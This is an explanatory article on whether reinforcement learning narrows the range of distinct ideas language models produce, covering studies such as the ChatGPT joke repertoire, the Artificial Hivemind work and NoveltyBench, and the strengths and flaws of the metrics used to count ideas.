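# Does reinforcement learning reduce the number of distinct ideas a language model produces?

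## What does it mean for a model to have fewer ideas?

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Companies that turn such models into chatbots train them further, usually in part with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model produces responses, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Many users notice that chatbots repeat themselves, and people often blame RL. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the writer Gwern's website, attributes a severe loss of diversity in what models write to RL from human preferences and similar methods.

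In an early study, *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) asked ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times over ten days in January 2023 and collected 1,008 jokes. They rotated through ten phrasings of the request, such as "I would love to hear a joke", and opened a new conversation each time so that earlier jokes couldn't influence later ones. Deleting exact duplicates left 348 texts, and removing opening remarks and stray line breaks left 128. They then merged texts that made the same pun in different words. For example, jokes about why the bicycle fell over and why it didn't stand up by itself counted as one, because in both the bicycle was "two-tired". After merging, 25 jokes accounted for over 90% of the 1,008, and four of those (the award-winning scarecrow, the blushing tomato, the sad maths book and the untrustworthy atoms) accounted for about half.

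An "idea" here is a group of responses with the same content, however they are worded. Somebody has to decide which responses belong together, and the number of ideas depends on how strict that person is. Jentzsch and Kersting merged the two bicycle jokes, but they counted a duck crossing a playground and a chicken crossing a playground separately.

The study is good evidence that the ChatGPT of early 2023 had a tiny repertoire of jokes, but weak evidence about the cause. Jentzsch and Kersting suspected that the model had memorised these jokes during training, perhaps in the RL step, but they had no access to earlier versions for comparison. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses without any reward, can produce much the same repertoire. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists ten answers to "Tell me a funny joke"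 from a model trained this way. They contain five distinct jokes. One about a chicken at a séance appears four times and one about untrustworthy atoms appears three times, and both were also among ChatGPT's 25.

### What sampling draws from

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given all the tokens so far (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so for a given prompt, every response the model could give has a probability. The probability of an idea is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that express it.

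To sample a response, the software picks a token at random from this distribution, appends it, and repeats until the response is complete. Repeated sampling means sending the same prompt many times in separate conversations, which is roughly what Jentzsch and Kersting did with their ten phrasings. Responses that make up a noticeable share of the results are called modes, and "mode collapse" usually means that the distribution has become concentrated on a few of them.

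How often each answer appears depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, each one token long, with probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. A setting called temperature raises each probability to the power of 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to one. At *T* = 1 nothing changes. At *T* = 2 the common answer falls to about 0.83 and the others rise to about 0.08 each. At *T* = 0.5 the common answer rises to about 0.9998. Many systems also use a setting called top-p, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a chosen share of the probability. If that share is 95%, the first token reaches it alone, so the other two answers can never appear.

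A comparison between two models is therefore of little use unless their sampling settings match. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled every model at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, although the developers of their starting model recommend a temperature of 1.0. Matching the settings makes the comparison fair, but it means running one of the models outside its normal conditions.

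Temperature also operates on tokens rather than ideas. A model can be about equally likely to open with "Sure" or "Here's one" and still always tell the scarecrow joke. EleutherAI, in *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, measures variety in next-token predictions separately from variety in finished outputs, and finds that stages of training affect the two differently. They can even move in opposite directions. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, found RL-trained models whose token choices had become more uncertain on average while their final answers had become less varied.

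### The stages a model passes through

Training starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict text. It continues a document and doesn't reliably answer questions. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model, completing the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model wrote George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties, much as a scraped web page might.

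All training after the base model is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which keeps the same next-token objective but trains the model on example prompts with good responses, written by people or other models. After SFT, the model answers in the format of an assistant.

Preference tuning comes next, and developers have two main ways to do it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which response they would prefer, and an RL algorithm trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same objective but trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model or an RL loop. Narrowing after DPO is therefore evidence about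 preference data and the shared objective, but only indirect evidence about RL.

The newest stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program checks the response, for instance by comparing a final answer with the known solution or running code against tests, and the reward depends on whether the response passes. Developers use RLVR mostly for mathematics, programming and other tasks where correctness is easy to check.

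The full order is base model, SFT, RLHF or DPO, and then RLVR, though developers skip and repeat stages. Chatbot users see only the final model. To find out what a single stage did, researchers need saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, from before and after that stage, and companies rarely release them. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, is valuable because the developers released checkpoints from every stage, along with a variant that goes straight from the base model to RL.

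### The claim, stated so that it could be false

The claim to test is that, with the same prompt and sampling settings, a model produces fewer distinct ideas in *n* samples after RL than it did before RL. Comparing ChatGPT with a human comedian or an unrelated base model would not test this claim, because neither is the same model before RL. The claim includes *n* because the answer can depend on the number of samples.

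An experiment by Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), reported in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, comes very close to this form. They gave the model Qwen3-30B the code for training a small language model and asked it to propose improvements. An automated system implemented and ran each proposal, and the result served as the reward. The prompt stayed the same throughout, and the model produced 128 proposals in each round. Before any RL, 51 of the 128 were one of two common ideas: swapping one standard normalisation layer for another, or averaging successive snapshots of the model. By round 68, 119 were. Si and colleagues didn't count all the distinct ideas, but their figures limit how many there could have been. The first batch could have contained up to 79. The batch at round 68 had only nine proposals outside the two common ideas, so it contained at most eleven. The experiment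 shows that RL can reduce the number of distinct ideas, though the setting is unusual because the model trained on the same prompt that supplied the counts, whereas a chatbot's RL covers a great many prompts.

Three neighbouring claims often travel with this one, and each could be true without it.

Repetitive wording doesn't necessarily mean that a chatbot has few ideas, because a model can express many different ideas in the same sentence pattern. It can also phrase one idea in many ways. Karouzos and colleagues report that after post-training, wording stayed varied or became more varied while the range of meanings narrowed, so a count of repeated phrases would have missed the change.

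Another meaning is that the model gives similar answers to different prompts. A chatbot might rhyme every poem, whatever the topic or instructions, and still be able to write a hundred different rhyming poems about the sea. The joke study does not fully separate similarity across prompts from similarity within one prompt, because it pools ten phrasings of what was plainly the same request.

The last is that models from different companies agree with one another. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) sampled 25 models 50 times each on open-ended requests and found that the 50 most similar responses to a request came, on average, from about eight different models. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the paper's baseline for similarity, responses to unrelated prompts, is too easy to beat, since any two answers to the same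 question will have something in common. They found a smaller effect that survives a stricter baseline, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. Agreement between models is also distinct from variety within one, since two models could each tell only one joke and still tell different jokes.

### Rare ideas and vanished ideas

Go back to the three answers with probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and call them three ideas. How many will a user see in *n* samples? Each sample misses an idea of probability *p* with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The expected number of distinct ideas is therefore the sum, over all ideas, of the chance that each turns up at least once:

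$$E[D_n] = \sum_i \left[1 - (1 - p_i)^n\right]$$

In ten samples, the common idea is almost certain to appear and each rare idea has just under a 10% chance, so the expected number of distinct ideas is about 1.2. In three hundred samples, each rare idea has about a 95% chance of appearing, and the expected number rises to about 2.9.

Suppose the three ideas were equally likely before RL. Ten samples would then have contained 2.9 of them on average. Someone who compares ten samples from before RL with ten from after will conclude that RL destroyed most of the model's ideas, while someone who compares three hundred from each will see almost no loss. Both measurements are correct, because the model can still produce all three ideas but RL has made two of them rare.

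No number of samples would bring back an idea that had truly vanished, but in practice it is hard to tell a vanished idea from a very rare one. Wu and colleagues point out that the function that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so strictly no response disappears unless the sampling software truncates the distribution. But a response can become so unlikely that nobody will ever draw it. Failing to see an idea in three hundred samples is weak evidence that it has gone, since an idea with a probability of 1% would be missed in that many samples about one time in twenty.

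The number of samples can change which of two models looks more varied. For example, one model might have three equally likely ideas, while another gives a single idea 90% of the time and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over a hundred others. In ten samples, the first model produces 2.9 distinct ideas on average and the second produces 2.0. In three hundred samples, the first produces 3 and the second about 27.

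### Who needs the other ideas

How much this matters depends on how many samples someone takes and what they want from them. Someone looking for a café name or a gift idea will ask a few times and stop, so for them an idea the model rarely produces is practically the same as one it no longer produces at all.

Some methods generate hundreds or thousands of candidate answers, test or score them, and keep the best, which helps only if the candidates differ. Si and colleagues saw the effect in their experiment, where the average reward of the proposals rose over the 68 rounds, but the reward of the best proposal in each round fluctuated with no clear upward trend. The higher average was not much use to someone looking for one breakthrough. Such a search may still find rare ideas, but it needs more samples to find each one.

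On questions where people disagree, the missing ideas may be somebody's considered view. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes between a model that rarely expresses a view by default and one that fails to express it even on request. The first can be harmless, as when a chatbot suggests a meat recipe but switches once the user mentions being vegan. The researchers trained models on everyday dilemmas, always towards one side of a cultural divide such as individualism against collectivism, and then instructed the models to answer from the other side. With SFT, RLHF and DPO alike, the favoured side took over the default answers, and the models also became worse at following the instruction, mostly because they could no longer tell which answer matched the requested view. The training was deliberately far more lopsided than a real chatbot's, so the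 size of the effect doesn't carry over to commercial products. After further fine-tuning purely on recognising which answer expressed which view, the models could again take the other side in many of the cases where they had failed, though their defaults stayed mostly where the lopsided training had put them.

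## How can fewer ideas be told from fewer phrasings?

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot ten times, in ten separate conversations, for a one-sentence metaphor for time, and gets these answers:

1. Time is a river that never flows backwards.
2. The years run past us like moving water.
3. We drift downstream on a current of days.
4. Hours pour towards the sea and never return.
5. Every moment is a stream already slipping by.
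6. Life floats along on water nobody can dam.
7. Time weaves our separate days into one cloth.
8. A patient loom turns hours into finished fabric.
9. The years are threads on a weaver's frame.
10. Time is a thief who pockets our youth.

All ten sentences are worded differently, but most readers would find only three ideas in them: six sentences compare time to flowing water, three to weaving and one to a thief. A good measure of the number of ideas should give a value near three for this set, and near one for ten differently worded sentences that all compare time to a river. Most of the popular measures fail this test, often because they were designed for another purpose.

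### Counting words

The simplest measures look only at strings of words. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, and Distinct-*n* is the share of n-grams in a set of responses that are different from one another:

$$\text{Distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

The ten metaphors contain 80 words, 60 of them different, so Distinct-1 is 0.75. They contain 70 two-word sequences, 65 of them different, so Distinct-2 is 0.93. Without the weaver and thief metaphors, the six river metaphors score 0.85 and 0.98, so both scores rise even though two of the three ideas are gone.

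Length is part of the problem. Words like "a" and "the" keep coming round again as a text grows, so longer responses get lower scores. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) found a roughly linear decline with response length on six collections of dialogue and social media posts. If one stage of training makes a model wordier, Distinct-*n* will fall even if the model has as many ideas as before. The paper's remedy, Expectation-Adjusted Distinct (EAD), divides the number of different words, *N*, by the number one would expect if somebody drew all *C* words at random from a vocabulary of size *V*:

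$$\text{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, the ten metaphors score 0.78 and the six rivers 0.87. The correction hardly matters in texts this short, and the six rivers still score higher, partly because the formula treats all words as equally likely, while "a" appears in six of the ten sentences. The score can also exceed 1. For example, a text of eighty different words would score 1.04. EAD measures vocabulary better than plain Distinct does, but it still measures vocabulary rather than ideas.

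Self-BLEU comes from machine translation, where BLEU measures how many of a translation's n-grams also occur in reference translations. Self-BLEU treats the other responses in the set as the references and averages the result:

$$\text{Self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{BLEU}\big(x_i,\ \{x_j : j \neq i\}\big)$$

A high score means the set is repetitive. No four-word sequence appears in more than one of the metaphors, so the usual four-word version, without smoothing, gives them zero, the best possible score. The only three-word sequence that two of them share is "time is a", which appears in the thief metaphor and one of the river metaphors. By this measure, the thief, the one really different idea, looks less original than "Life floats along on water nobody can dam".

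Self-BLEU also depends heavily on its settings. In *Texygen* (2018), the benchmark that introduced it, a model trained by ordinary next-word prediction scored 0.92 when the measure counted runs of up to two words and 0.41 when it counted runs of up to five. The number of sentences matters too, because comparing each sentence with more others gives it more chances of a match. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) notes that Texygen's paper didn't make clear how many sentences it used, and uses 1,000 itself, scoring each against the other 999.

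Random noise scores well on all of these measures. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, built a system that switches between a base model and its post-trained version while writing. Random switching looked competitive on word-based measures, but it produced none of the best combinations of diversity and quality when they measured variety of meaning with semantic entropy (explained below).

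The opposite mistake is to infer varied content from a rich vocabulary. Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026), in *SlopBench*, gave 18 models 112 everyday writing tasks, up to ten times each. They measured vocabulary with MTLD, which is roughly how many words a text runs before repetition pulls the share of different words below a fixed threshold. Every model scored higher than the matching human corpus in all four kinds of text (emails, essays, social posts and workplace chat). Some of the gap may come from length, since the human tweets and chat messages were very short. In emails, the fairest comparison, the models scored between 107.3 and 149.8, and the human corpus scored 101.5.

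Roongta and colleagues also checked how often a model began its answers to the same task with the same five words. On a scale where 0 means never and 100 means always, Mistral Large scored 91.2, or 90.0 after they removed greetings and headings, even though its vocabulary score (MTLD) was about average for the group. MTLD measures each text separately, so a chatbot that wrote the same email ten times would score the same as one that wrote it once. The MTLD results are a fair reply to people who complain that AI prose has a poor vocabulary, but they provide almost no evidence about the number of ideas.

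### Distances between meanings

To get closer to content, researchers use an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The diversity of *n* responses is then the average distance over all pairs:

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\big)$$

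Ten metaphors make 45 pairs, of which 18 share an idea and 27 don't. Suppose one embedding model gives pairs that share an idea a similarity of 0.8 and the others 0.5. The average distance (one minus similarity) is then 0.38. A second model that gives any two sentences about time a high similarity might score the same pairs 0.9 and 0.7, for an average distance of 0.22. Both models separate the three ideas, but neither average shows that there are three, and averages from studies that used different models aren't comparable.

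Embedding distance also mixes meaning with topic, tone and format. If a chatbot wrote half its river answers as haiku and half as business advice, the average distance would probably rise even though every answer was still a river. Nonsensical text can look diverse too. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) had several models write short programs. The base model looked the most diverse by embedding distance, although very few of its programs ran properly. The researchers note that developers mostly train and test embedding models on human writing, so there is little reason to trust these models on a base model's odder outputs.

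*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) tests how well these measures match human judgment. Tevet and Berant asked crowd workers to write five responses to a prompt with content as different as possible. The same workers then picked one of their responses and rephrased it five times, keeping the content the same. All the sets therefore varied in wording, but only half varied in content, and a measure of content should distinguish the two halves. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure's score and the type of set, for 200 sets per task. With two equal groups and no tied scores, the highest possible correlation is about 0.87.

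| Task | Distinct-*n* | Best embedding measure | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a short story | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Replying to a Reddit comment | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Continuing a three-word prompt | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

Human raters who hadn't written the responses were close to perfect at telling which sets of stories had varied content. Embeddings came second and word counts a distant third. On Reddit replies, even the raters found this hard. The embedding models date from 2019, so newer ones may do better. The word-count result should still hold, since the formula hasn't changed.

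Tevet and Berant also ran a test in which a model wrote the responses and only the sampling temperature varied. Word counts tracked temperature more closely than human ratings did, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.91 for Distinct-*n* against 0.69 to 0.81 for the ratings. They take this to mean that temperature mostly changes the wording. However, human raters marked badly written sets as less diverse unless told to ignore quality, and they struggled with more than ten responses at a time, so one person can't judge a few hundred samples at once.

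### Sorting responses into groups

An average distance doesn't count anything. A count needs a grouping rule.

Some rules use natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (2022) applied NLI to measuring diversity. A simple score of this kind adds a point for every pair of responses that contradict each other and subtracts one for every pair in which the first entails the second. This makes sense for opinions and factual claims but not for metaphors, because calling something a river neither entails nor contradicts calling it a loom. A strict NLI model would label nearly every pair of metaphors neutral, so the score would be close to zero whether ten metaphors shared a few images or each used a different one.

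NLI can also sort responses into groups. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) groups two responses together if each entails the other. This works for short factual answers ("Paris" and "It's Paris") but becomes less reliable as answers get longer. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives an example in which two correct descriptions of mammals fail the test because one adds "like humans and dogs". The rule could easily count ten ideas among the metaphors. Implementations usually go through the responses one by one, adding each to a matching group or starting a new group if none matches. A sentence about a river of threads might then be grouped with the rivers or the weavers, depending on which group came first.

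A more flexible option is to train a classifier on human decisions about which responses count as the same, or to ask a language model to judge. Wang, Yang and colleagues used a classifier from NoveltyBench, a benchmark of open-ended requests, on ten responses per prompt from two versions of Llama 3 8B. The base model's responses fell into 8.13 groups on average, and the post-trained version's fell into 2.58. These counts are much easier to interpret than a distance of 0.38, but they depend on which responses the classifier treats as the same. They also compare the model before and after all of post-training, so they don't isolate the effect of RL.

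The number of ideas depends heavily on the similarity threshold above which two metaphors count as the same idea. With the first embedding model above as the judge, a threshold of 0.7 gives three ideas, 0.9 gives ten, and 0.4 gives one. A language model acting as judge also has a threshold, but it is implicit in the wording of its instructions, which makes it harder to find and to hold constant.

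*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared several of these methods with groups that a person had made by hand. A language model judging entailment, a dedicated NLI model and a clustering of embeddings each agreed with the person on roughly 80 to 90% of pairs. Ten responses form 45 pairs, so at that rate between four and nine pairs would be wrong, and in some procedures a single false match can merge two groups.

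### From groups to an effective number

Once the responses are in groups, there are several ways to summarise them. Let *p*ₖ be the share of responses in group *k*, so that the metaphors have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The plain count is three, but a model that gives rivers 98% of the time could have a count of three too. The chance that two random draws differ in idea takes the proportions into account:

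$$1-\sum_k p_k^2 = 1-(0.36+0.09+0.01) = 0.54$$

(That is for draws with replacement. Among the 45 actual pairs of sentences, 27 differ, which is 0.60.) Ecologists, who face the same problem with species, turn such figures into an effective number: the number of equally common ideas that would give the same score. Two versions are in wide use:

$$\frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2}\approx 2.2 \qquad\qquad \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)\approx 2.5$$

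The first is the inverse Simpson index and the second is the exponential of Shannon entropy. Both equal *k* when there are *k* equally common ideas, but the Simpson index gives less weight to rare ones. If the thief sample were replaced by a seventh river sample, the plain count would fall from 3 to 2, the Shannon version from 2.5 to 1.8, and the Simpson version from 2.2 to 1.7. Anyone worried about losing unusual ideas should therefore also look at the plain count, and take enough samples to make it reliable.

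Shannon entropy over groups of meaning is called semantic entropy. *Semantic Uncertainty* proposed it to detect when a model doesn't know an answer, on the theory that a model that gives five different answers to a factual question is probably guessing. The method samples responses, groups them by two-way entailment, adds up the model's probabilities within each group, and takes the entropy of the totals. When the probabilities aren't available, as with many commercial chatbots, a discrete version described in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) uses each group's share of the samples instead. The discrete entropy for the metaphors is 0.90, and its exponential is the 2.5 above. Semantic entropy is only as accurate as the grouping. Two-way entailment might find ten ideas here, which would make the exponential 10.

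The Vendi Score tries to do without hard groups. *The Vendi Score* (2022) starts from a table *K* of similarities between every pair of responses, with 1s on the diagonal. Dividing the table by *n* and computing its eigenvalues λ splits the variation into independent directions, each with a share of the total, and the score is the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

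*VendiRL* (2025) explains that the score is 1 if all responses are identical and *n* if no two have anything in common. If responses have a similarity of 1 when they share an idea and 0 when they don't, the eigenvalues for the metaphors are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the score is again 2.5.

Real similarities are never that clean. With the two embedding models from before, the same ten sentences get a Vendi Score of 3.5 (similarities of 0.8 and 0.5) or 2.3 (0.9 and 0.7). The first score is higher than the actual count of three ideas because each river sentence differs from the next by 0.2, and those small differences in phrasing add up. So the score can rise just because the phrasing has become more varied. Kernel Language Entropy applies similar mathematics to a graph of entailments. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) points out that this method can represent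 responses that are related but not equivalent, which hard groups can't do. That helps when the boundaries between ideas are fuzzy, but it moves the decision about what counts as similar into the similarity function, where readers are less likely to question it.

Like the plain count, all these summaries depend on the sample size. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) notes that the Vendi Score of *n* samples differs from the score of the distribution they came from. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) suggests keeping only the largest eigenvalues and spreading the sum of the rest evenly among them, so that the score converges with fewer samples.

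### Running the answers

Researchers can check whether two programs do the same thing by running them, instead of asking another model whether they mean the same thing. Shypula and colleagues took 108 competitive programming problems and kept only the format of the input, such as a list of tuples of four real numbers, so the models could write any function that took that input. For each problem, the researchers sampled 32 programs and ran them all on a fixed set of test inputs. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test, and two valid programs counted as the same if their outputs matched on every test. The first of the study's two scores is the number of different behaviours among the valid programs, divided by the number of samples.

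Two programs that produce different outputs definitely do different things, whereas no judge can be as certain that two metaphors express different ideas. Programs that produce the same outputs in testing may still do different things, because the tests may miss an input on which they differ. Shypula and colleagues accept this error because it can only make a model look less diverse. A more basic limit is that programs can produce the same output by different methods. A program that sorts a list by swapping neighbours and one that sorts by merging halves return identical results, so this checker counts them as one idea, though a programming teacher would count two.

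The validity test let them compare the different kinds of measure on the same programs. Among the valid programs, preference-tuned models repeated the same behaviour more often than models with only supervised fine-tuning, but the word-based score showed no significant difference. Word counts alone would have missed the repetition, as with the models that Karouzos and colleagues tested.

Their first score divides the number of behaviours by the number of samples, which penalises large samples. The three metaphor ideas score 0.3 in a batch of ten and 0.03 in a batch of a hundred. To compare sets of different sizes, they switched to the share of pairs that differ, but they count a working program and a broken one as a differing pair. A model that writes the same working program 16 times and programs that crash the other 16 times therefore scores 0.52, while a model that writes that working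 program all 32 times scores 0, even though both have only one idea.

### Entropy that stays high

During RL, developers often track token entropy, the model's average uncertainty about the next token, to judge whether the model is still exploring. But Wu and colleagues found that token entropy can rise while answers converge, so it can't replace a count of ideas.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe a related failure that they call template collapse. They trained small language models with RL on tasks such as box-pushing puzzles, arithmetic and online shopping, in which the model writes out some reasoning before it acts. Write *X* for the prompt and *Z* for the reasoning. The total variety of reasoning over all prompts splits into two parts:

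$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z\mid X)$$

*H(Z|X)* is the variety within a single prompt, which ordinary entropy monitoring tracks. The mutual information, *I(X;Z)*, measures how much the reasoning depends on the prompt. If a model is asked for ten metaphors for time and ten for memory, and gives six rivers, three weavers and a thief both times, the variety within each prompt is fine, at 0.90 nats. But the mutual information is zero, because a metaphor gives no clue to which prompt it answered.

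To estimate mutual information, the researchers computed how likely the model was to write each piece of reasoning under every prompt in the batch. If the reasoning was about as likely under other prompts as under its own, it probably didn't depend on the prompt. In training runs without their proposed fix, this measure fell early while entropy stayed high. Across many runs, their best estimate of mutual information had a correlation of +0.39 with success at the task, and the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. None of these correlations is strong, but higher entropy went with slightly lower success.

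Template collapse is repetition *across* prompts, so it isn't evidence for or against the claim that RL leaves a model with fewer ideas for any one prompt. *RAGEN-2* calculates within-prompt entropy from the probabilities of exact wordings, so that entropy could stay high whether the model produces one idea or twenty.

### How much to merge

The metaphors have counted as three ideas so far because most readers would sort them by image. A philosopher might sort them by the claim about time and find six. Two of the water sentences are about time being irreversible (the river that never flows backwards, the hours that never return), two are about time carrying people along, and two are about it passing them by. Two of the weaver sentences turn time into cloth, and one describes years as threads waiting on a frame. The thief is the sixth idea. Somebody else might only care whether time is compared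 to nature or to human activity, and find two.

| What counts as the same idea | Group sizes | Ideas | Chance two draws differ | Effective number (Simpson) | Effective number (Shannon) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any metaphor for time | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Nature or human activity | 6, 4 | 2 | 0.48 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| The image | 6, 3, 1 | 3 | 0.54 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| The claim about time | 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 6 | 0.82 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
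| The exact wording | ten of 1 | 10 | 0.90 | 10 | 10 |

None of these rows is the correct one. Tevet and Berant describe diversity as a tree in which content divides into aspects such as sentiment and relevance, form divides into aspects such as syntax and vocabulary, and those aspects divide again. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that diversity means nothing until someone specifies which differences matter and to whom. He asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for love stories about a nurse and found that they defaulted to a woman in a heterosexual relationship. A classifier that sorted the same stories by setting or plot might correctly have found plenty of variety.

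The choice of grouping can change which of two models appears to have more ideas. Suppose a second model answers with four rivers that never flow backwards, three weavers who make cloth and three thieves who steal youth. When answers are grouped by image, its effective number of ideas (Simpson) is 2.9, compared with 2.2 for the first model. When they are grouped by claim, its effective number is still 2.9, but the first model's is 5.6. If these were the same model before and after RL, one researcher could report that training had increased its number of ideas and another, using the same data, that training had roughly halved it.

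Readers can't interpret a claim that a model "went from eight ideas to three" without the rule used to group responses, including examples of pairs it merges and pairs it keeps apart. They also need to know whether people, a classifier, or a judge model applied the rule, and for a judge model, its exact instructions and threshold. The study should check the rule against human decisions on the same kind of response, since a method that works on trivia may fail on poems. It should also report the number of samples per prompt, the sampling settings, the typical response length, how it treated broken or irrelevant responses, and whether it used a plain count or an effective number. Ideally it would show the result for at least one coarser and one finer grouping, because a drop that appears in all of them is much harder to attribute to the choice of grouping. If the researchers publish the raw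 responses, others can group them differently and count again.

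## Do chatbots repeat the same ideas on open-ended requests?

If you ask a chatbot for a metaphor for time ten times, it will usually compare time to a river in more than six of its answers. The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* uses almost the same request. The researchers collected 50 responses from each of 25 models and plotted their embeddings in two dimensions. The responses formed two clusters, a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

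Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They used another model, Claude Fable 5, to list what each response compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses, sculptors in 18.4%, pickpockets in 16.4% and weavers in 13.6%. The shares add up to more than 100% because some responses used several metaphors. Among the 617 responses that used only one, 85.1% compared time to a river, and the effective number of ideas (the Shannon version) was 1.86.

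Under the same labelling, 90.2% of responses from 43 of the original study's models used a river metaphor and only 3.3% used a weaving one, so the second cluster was mostly an artifact of the plot. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, a two-dimensional plot preserved only 25 to 41% of the variation between responses, depending on the topic and the embedding model. The responses are better described as one dominant idea with a long tail of rare ones than as two clusters, though much of the tail came from five models that tended to list several metaphors in one answer.

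Of the twelve topics that the researchers fixed in advance, including love, food and the Internet, time produced the least variety within a single model. Averaged over all twelve, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the responses that the labelling model could classify. The average effective number of ideas was 3.34, which is higher than the 1.86 for time but still small for fifteen models combined.

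### Repetition on ordinary requests

The main measurement in *Artificial Hivemind* covers a wider range of requests, using 100 open-ended queries from real chatbot conversations, such as a request for a motto or a product description. The researchers sampled each of the 25 models 50 times per query at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. For each model and query, they averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of responses. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases and above 0.9 in about 44%. Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models once produced the same self-help motto word for word.

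Whether 0.8 is high depends on the similarity scores the embedding model gives to responses that express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues compared pairs of such responses to the same prompt, with ideas such as a river and a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how they sorted the ideas, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8.

These figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose that pairs with different ideas have an average similarity of 0.7 and that pairs with the same idea are word-for-word identical, with a similarity of 1. An overall average of 0.8 would then mean that two thirds of the pairs differed in idea, as they would if three ideas were equally common. Real restatements of an idea score below 1, so the true share of differing pairs would be lower, but an average just above 0.8 could still come from a few ideas in regular use. With an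 average of 0.9, at most a third of the pairs could differ, which gives an effective number of ideas (the Simpson version) of at most about 1.5. The 0.7 varies from prompt to prompt, so the calculation isn't reliable for any single case. But it suggests that the 44% of cases above 0.9 are much better evidence of repeated ideas than the 79% above 0.8.

### Counting distinct answers

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts distinct answers directly. Each of 20 models answered each of 1,100 prompts ten times, at temperature 1. The team wrote 100 of the prompts and took the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. Two answers counted as different if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot and different character names counted as one answer.

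The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100. The classifier matched the human labels on 79% of the test pairs according to the paper's main text, but 71% according to its appendix. The table shows the average number of distinct answers out of ten for some of the models.

| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|
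| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.85 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.49 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.24 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 |

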